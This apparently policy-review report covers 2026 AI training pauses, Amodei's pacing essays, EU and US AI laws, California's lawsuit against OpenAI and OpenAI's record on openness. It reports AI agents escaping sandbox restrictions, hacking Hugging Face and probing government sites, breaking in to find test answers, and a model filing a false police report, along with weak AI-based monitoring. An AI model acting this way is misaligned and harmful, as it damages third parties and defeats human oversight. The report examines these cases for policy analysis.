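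The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so the grades do not reflect the attack or the pauses that followed. Earlier editions appeared in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, so another should follow around the end of 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It also held back its largest planned training run. The newspaper reported that this hold was still in force in mid-September, but OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), dates the restart to 28 August.

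On 7 August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its framework. Reuters reported that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, but the company cited it only after a public failure, so it is hard to know what the framework would have achieved alone.

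OpenAI's second pause, in late September, had a clearer trigger. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during a training run, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, the company paused because something had already gone wrong. A pause pledge is supposed to take effect earlier, when tests show that a model is dangerous but before it does damage.

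Anthropic's main pause came later and had no such trigger. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and promised to wait longer if this work was not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued.

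La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay, which he presented as a voluntary move to a higher standard. This makes the delay the closest thing in 2026 to the pause described in the old policy, although Anthropic had removed that rule nine months earlier.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, questions whether anyone can verify Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The delay also did not interrupt sales. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

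Still, according to the blog, the delay was probably real. Anthropic had told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. It also warned them that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the pause.

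Anthropic had also delayed the general release of its model Mythos, though not its development, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. A handful of trusted organisations were already using the model in April.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which then do the same. He writes that this has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars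 in damage.

In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He now argues that developers could use an extra year or two to study systems that actually deceive people and break into computers.

By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He proposes three steps:

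1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify that everyone complies.

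Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they could give each company in the two-company example a way to know whether the other has really paused, which neither has now.

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

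Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is likely to lead to terrible outcomes but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leader would keep its lead. This is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake. Amodei himself asks for government involvement.

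Governments were less receptive than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had made agreement harder by insisting that China must not overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he still supported restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

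### What followed by December

Evaluators had started work inside Anthropic by the end of November, and OpenAI had signed its four agreements. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the companies had not announced any common limit on the pace of development, and the two governments had not agreed to slow down.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model helps to improve the next one, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Mynavi News reports that the waiting period would last about 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, and that regulators could extend it. Regulators could also block the training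 or release of a model that failed to meet the standards for its level of ability.

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security research can continue. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

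Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. The line is hard to draw, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Embedded evaluators could check some of these decisions and confirm when pretraining begins, if Anthropic lets them see the records and publish their findings.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection: Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which draws other companies into both races. He also thinks that the safety practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals that copied Anthropic's 14-day wait would go only slightly more slowly towards the same danger.

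Amodei argues that a law should require a much longer wait. Anthropic would stop for two weeks on its own, but for two or three months only if its rivals had to stop too.

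## Laws and regulation

Amodei's waiting period would need a binding rule, meaning a legal requirement backed by a penalty or a court order, because no company can make its rivals wait. The laws now in force in Europe and California are less demanding. They mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk, publish some of what they write, and report certain accidents.

### Four kinds of binding rule

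Licensing takes effect earlier than other forms of regulation, because a developer must get an authority's approval before it releases a model, or even before it trains one, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. Refusing a licence can keep a dangerous model from reaching anyone. But officials have to judge a product that its own makers do not fully understand, and waiting for approval delays useful models too.

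A duty to disclose leaves a developer free to release what it likes, provided it publishes certain documents or reports certain events to the government. The burden on developers is small, but the duty protects people only if somebody reads the documents and can act on them.

A required audit has an outsider check whether the company's claims about itself are true. Its weakness is that the company often chooses and pays the auditor.

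Under liability law, a court orders a developer to pay for harm it has caused or to change its conduct. The prospect of this should make developers more careful beforehand, without anyone having to predict which precautions will matter. But the threat stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company owns. If a company worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of harm, it could pay for at most a fifth of the damage. Insurance may not cover the rest. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups, cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

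Most laws combine more than one of these:

| Law | Licence before release | Disclosure | Required audit | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | No | Yes | Not routinely, but the European Commission can order an evaluation | Fines for breaking the duties |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | No | Penalties for breaking the duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes | No | Penalties for breaking the duties |
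| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | No | Yes | Yes, every year | Yes, including for harm |
| California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws | No | No | No | Yes, including for harm |

California's legislature wrote the laws in the last row long before anyone was training frontier models, and they apply to every kind of business.

### The case for regulation

People who want binding rules for AI developers usually reason like this:

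1. Voluntary promises fail under competition.
2. A law binds rivals equally.
3. Regulators can tell compliance from pretence.
4. The protection is worth what it costs.

The best evidence for the first premise is that four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause. But an audit found evidence that companies had kept about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November although no law required it to. Promises seem to fail when they are expensive to keep. That narrower claim is enough for the argument, since a law would be most useful for expensive precautions.

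An AI law can bind only companies that operate or sell in the territory it covers. The EU AI Act, for example, applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, but a company can avoid it by staying out of that market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new set of models from the EU, which it blamed on unpredictable regulation. No American or European law can make Alibaba or DeepSeek slow down the training of a model in China.

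Equal treatment also achieves little if the penalty for breaking the law is small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public. A company might still obey, but to protect its reputation rather than to avoid the fine.

The third premise is the weakest. Checking whether a company tested its model well is much harder than checking whether it published a document, which anyone can do. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that evaluation groups such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or restrain the models only through written instructions. A regulator who asked for the monitoring records would therefore often receive an AI system's reports on the model.

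Volkswagen deceived regulators about its cars' emissions for years, despite precise legal limits and an official test. Independent researchers helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road instead of in the laboratory. This suggests that regulators can detect deception if someone tests the product under conditions the company doesn't control, which is an argument for audits rather than disclosure alone.

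Whether the protection is worth the cost depends on the rule. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. A rule that costs the industry $1 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by at least one percentage point. A rule that costs $10 million a year has to lower it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Disclosure duties probably cost closer to $10 million a year, while licensing could cost far more than $1 billion if it delayed every new model by months. Nobody has measured how much either would reduce the risk. Still, someone can accept all four premises for a disclosure law and reject the fourth for a licensing law.

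### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by attacking it.

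Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must comply another way. For the most capable models, signatories agree to write a safety framework and, in many cases, to let outside evaluators test the model. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days.

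A developer that breaks its duties faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the maximum is 3% of turnover, so a firm with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below it, the maximum is €15 million, which takes a larger share of turnover the smaller the firm is. It equals 15% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of €100 million, though the Commission has to keep any actual fine proportionate.

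The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This gives the Commission more power over a dangerous model than a fine would, though unlike a licensing system, it lets developers release a model without prior approval.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect at the start of 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

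A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, but "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," says Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Cautious companies therefore take on more legal risk than careless ones, because a detailed framework gives a company more commitments it can break. However, a developer that changes its framework has to publish the new version and explain the change, so it cannot quietly drop a rule.

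SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the July attack on Hugging Face below the threshold for reporting. This fits the statute's definition, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

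Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. His view has some merit, because SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The bill would also have required annual audits and a way to shut a model down.

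New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315.

### What companies say about regulation and which bills they support

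In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, which would not have required a licence, arguing that the federal government should make such rules.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called AI too important not to regulate. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has written about the need for "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence", a passage that Platkin LLP quotes against his company. Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, and the *Financial Times* reported that their lobbyists were pressing for a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ban.

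| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice | Federal law that overrides state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed, then asked in 2026 for a stronger version | Signed | Asked for it |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Signed | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse the bill, but called the signed law a positive step | Refused to sign | Lobbied for the ten-year ban |
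| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse the bill | Signed, with reservations | Asked for it |

Anthropic's positions match its public statements most closely, but it also weakened SB 1047. It asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish poor safety practices before those practices caused harm, and the legislators largely agreed. Meta said it refused to sign the EU code because the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

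Pre-emption means overriding state law with federal law. A company can favour it without wanting to escape regulation, because one national rule would be easier to follow than fifty. But Congress has no general AI safety law to replace state laws, and pre-emption without one would leave developers with fewer rules. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. A similar provision then appeared in a proposed defence bill. That November, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced a letter opposing it from 36 state attorneys general of both parties.

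### Why a company would ask for rules

The race to develop AI gives developers an honest reason to want rules, since a law would hold their rivals to the same standard. Companies may also expect a law eventually and want to influence its wording, or hope that promising to support a future law will weaken support for a current bill. A company can have all of these motives at once, and its public statements do not distinguish between them. Its comments on a particular bill's text are better evidence, because they require it to choose between wordings that would burden it to different degrees.

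In August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and protect against models that get round internal security controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law.

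This would be a real extension, since it would cover the July attack. But OpenAI proposed to define an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would probably leave out an incident in the advocacy groups' lawsuit, in which an Anthropic model allegedly submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, because the model did not need to break through any security to do this. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack without a legal duty, so the change would have added little burden unless it expected more incidents of the same kind. Given how many it has reported since, it may well have expected them.

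### Do rules protect the leading companies?

Critics argue that AI regulation protects the companies that already lead. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance team that costs €10 million a year would take up 10% of turnover at a company with a turnover of €100 million, but only 0.05% at one with €20 billion. A large company might therefore welcome a rule that inconveniences it, because the same rule would ruin a smaller competitor.

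Supporters of these laws answer that the thresholds exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, so the smaller firm in the example would not need the team. This answer is good for SB 53 but less complete for the EU AI Act, whose systemic-risk duties depend mainly on computing power. A young company with little revenue and one very large model would have to meet them, and a fine near the €15 million limit could hurt it badly. Licensing would be even worse for newcomers, because a small company may run out of money while waiting for a decision.

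The companies' own behaviour is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta all tried to stop SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill had favoured the leading developers. Investors with a large stake in OpenAI have since spent heavily against candidates who favour state regulation. This evidence is consistent with a subtler version, in which companies oppose rules that would change their conduct and support rules that match what they already do. Anthropic, for example, already had a published safety framework when it endorsed a law requiring one. But it may have done both because it thought such frameworks were a good idea.

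### Enforcement so far

The Commission's first tool is a request for information. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives misleading answers, and can order an evaluation of a model if the information it receives is not enough. A fine for breaking the AI Act's main duties is probably a long way off. The Commission took nearly two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, another recent EU law for technology companies, and by December 2026 it had held its powers over AI models for only four months.

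The most forceful action in the United States came in June 2026, when the federal government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This worked much like refusing one company a licence. It shows that the government can hold back a model quickly, but other developers cannot learn from it what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into several AI companies, by contrast, concerns unfair or deceptive practices, which are illegal in any industry.

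Most state lawsuits against developers also use general law, and concern ordinary chatbot users rather than frontier risks. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint with ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In October eight more states filed suits alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI says it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. If the states win, chatbots may become safer, but the cases would not require any developer to contain an agent during testing.

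Allegations of SB 53 violations have come from outside government. In February, five weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year, including one involving GPT-6 Astra. Only the attorney general can bring a case seeking penalties under SB 53, and apparently he has not done so over any of these releases.

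### Did SB 53 change what OpenAI publishes?

The September allegations also allow a rare comparison of what a developer published before and after a law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53, does not include an assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI has committed to taking specific precautions for each tier.

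After the law took effect, OpenAI made a written commitment on loss of control that its older framework lacked. The timing and OpenAI's own explanation suggest that regulation was the reason. A spokesperson told Fortune that the document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements".

OpenAI's document may not be due to California's law alone. The EU's code of practice names the same four dangers, and OpenAI published the document three months before the Commission's powers began, so the European rules could have produced most of it without SB 53. California's influence on Anthropic is clearer, because the company published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. But Anthropic had been publishing a framework voluntarily since 2023, so the law mainly changed the form of its disclosures.

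Forlini found that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI assessed all three under the older framework and gave Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber capabilities. The company says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. It may have made the tier assessments without publishing them, in which case the dispute is about what its framework requires it to disclose.

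No court has settled that question. On the published record, the law led to a change in a document in May but not to the publication of any tier in the following four months. An audit would help because an auditor could ask to see the missing assessments. Reuters reports that legislators in Washington have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

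### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in the first suit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks. He compared the company to any other manufacturer, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

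The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, deliberately left out the safeguards it uses in its public products, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled. The state therefore considers the attack a foreseeable result of the company's choices, not the rebellion of a "rogue" system.

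OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. The complaint alleges that OpenAI now says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both statements could be true if the team saw the activity without understanding it, but the difference matters to a claim that OpenAI misled people about how closely it watched its agents.

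The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of losing control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

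OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be picking on OpenAI for a problem that every leading developer had found in its own models. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

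He is right that other developers have had similar incidents. This may help OpenAI argue that it met industry standards, but it is not a defense against the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what OpenAI itself said. Four days earlier, the advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, also for unfair competition.

### The two legal claims

The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the statute as intentionally broad. The state will have to show, for instance, that OpenAI's assurances about its testing were likely to deceive people. Proving that the testing was poor would not be enough for that part of the claim.

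The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. Californian courts have not always accepted such arguments about products. Cities and counties won a case against makers of lead paint, but in 2021 a judge rejected one against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that tests for dangerous capabilities have great social value, and many safety researchers would agree, though they would want the tests run in a better sandbox.

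The state wants a court order that changes how OpenAI develops and tests models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They would be much larger if it counted every customer who had read a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than the penalties.

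### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

The complaint doesn't include SB 53 in its first-page list of statutes or in its opening summary of the case. A plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice is "unlawful", so the state could still rely on SB 53. But it has asked for the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 penalties, not SB 53's, which can be 400 times as large.

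One likely reason is that SB 53 did not fit the facts, since the state had already decided that OpenAI was not obliged to report the Hugging Face attack. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 penalises a large developer that does not follow its published framework. Those policies may not have been part of the framework, or the attorney general may have preferred not to argue over the meaning of rules that OpenAI had written for itself.

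California's SB 53, a statute for frontier developers, had been in effect for seven months when the most notorious failure by a frontier developer happened, but the state relied on general laws that apply to any business. This is awkward for people who think AI needs its own laws. A broad law has the advantage that legislators don't have to foresee the accident. Those who wrote "death or bodily injury" into SB 53 were presumably thinking of weapons and power grids, not of agents that would break into another company to look for the answers to a test.

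General law is also a poor substitute for specific rules. Before July, it did not specify how well OpenAI had to isolate its agents, and a judge may take years to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unfair. A specific rule could require a developer to confirm that its agents are contained before resuming testing, as the government's voluntary guidance has advised since October. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have known what to do, and the state would have had less to prove.

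The two kinds of law can also support each other. A claim of deception needs a public statement to compare with the company's conduct, and SB 53 requires developers to make such statements. Another Californian law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but has no enforcement clause of its own, so the Institute for Law & AI expects the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. xAI is challenging the training data law in court as an unconstitutional taking of its trade secrets.

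Pre-emption would affect state laws about AI much more than general state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on such AI laws, and the version that passed the House exempted general laws that treat AI like any other product. That kind of ban would probably have blocked California's SB 53, but the state could still have sued OpenAI in November.

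## What "open" means, and OpenAI's promise of openness

California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework, but they may keep the models themselves secret. A company can therefore be open about its rules and closed about its technology, or the other way round. People call a developer "open" for publishing any of five different things:

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do with it | A case where the developer held other things back |
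|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Build on the method, if they can afford to | Google DeepMind described its language model Chinchilla in a 2022 paper but never released the model |
| Code and data | Inspect how a system works, or train their own version | Twitter published much of the code of its recommendation system in 2023, without the trained models |
| Weights | Download, run and modify the finished model | xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in 2024, without its training data or a research paper |
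| Safety information, such as test results | Judge the dangers, as far as the developer describes them | OpenAI published a document on GPT-4's risks in 2023 but kept the model's size secret |
| Governing documents, such as charters and company filings | See who is in charge and what they have promised | Anthropic's 2026 stock market filing is public, but the weights of its Claude models are not |

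A developer can also do most of these at once. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the weights, code and training data of its OLMo models, though the models are not at the frontier. Most models that companies advertise as "open source" come with weights and little else. DeepSeek publishes both weights and detailed papers, yet it got an F for safety frameworks in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

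### Why open weights are different

Nobody can take back a paper once people have copied it, but a reader who wants to use it still has to train a model, which is very expensive at the frontier. Someone who downloads weights already has the trained model.

When a developer sells access to a model through an interface, every request goes to the developer's computers. The developer can refuse a request, close an account, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. A model with open weights runs on the user's computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. The user can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and can keep using it after the developer deletes the original. A licence may forbid misuse, but the developer can't enforce it without finding out who is breaking it.

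In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Sam Altman cited this problem when he delayed an open model in July 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Developers clearly lose control of weights they release, but that doesn't establish whether the release makes everyone else less safe.

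### What OpenAI promised in 2015

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that any patents would "be shared with the world". Only the statement about patents was a firm promise, since encouraging researchers to publish doesn't oblige a company to let them. The announcement did not mention weights, training data or safety tests.

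OpenAI's promise of openness may have had a safety exception from the first day. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI as writing on its website that it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The announcement now on the site does not have the word "safely" in that sentence.

The founders' private emails, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, show how they understood the pledge. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, and suggested a project whose technology "belongs to the world". That phrase is about ownership, and a project could honour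 it without publishing anything.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He was responding to an article about a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump in AI's abilities. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, to which Musk replied "Yup".

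Sutskever added that sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat reports. OpenAI (2024) released the email in its own defence, but the main text of its post ends the quotation just before those words. The phrase suggests that openness had a competitive use from the start, because researchers like to publish and the new laboratory was trying to hire people away from Google.

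OpenAI told the public about the safety exception fairly early. An undated "About" page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, says "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but adds that the organisation expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The 2018 Charter went further, saying that OpenAI still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI also expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards. The Charter does not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

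The "About" page is a fair standard for judging what OpenAI did next. OpenAI planned to allow secrecy for safety but not for private benefit.

### From GPT-2 to the open models of 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text convincingly. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version but held back the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

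The decision caused a controversy that ACM SIGAI's *OpenAI* (2019) said raised questions about self-regulation. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a product too dangerous to release also implies that it is impressive. The following month OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money. But it gave away the whole model before the end of the year, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting a product, so the safety explanation is stronger.

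In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He credits that fear with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each one.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in a 2020 paper, including its size of 175 billion parameters, but never published its weights. Customers could use the model only through an interface. OpenAI's stated reasons for this were partly commercial. It said that the income would pay for research, that few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that the interface let it cut off anyone who misused the model. That September OpenAI also gave Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in it the year before, an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep weights from the public, but it does not explain why only one company could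 buy a licence.

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing the science as well. Its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason then, and that safety would become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. This is the clearest conflict with the "About" page, unless OpenAI's competitive position was itself a public benefit. OpenAI could argue that it was, because it believed a safety-minded laboratory had to stay at the front of the field, but any company could use the same kind of argument to justify keeping anything secret.

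In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights, but not the training data, of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI said they would give more people access to AI and let them run it on their own machines. Before the release, it retrained the larger model for biological and cyber tasks and concluded that even this version did not reach the "high" level in its safety framework.

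Competition may also explain the release. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, and Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. OpenAI released GPT-5, its stronger and more profitable model, two days after the open ones but kept it closed.

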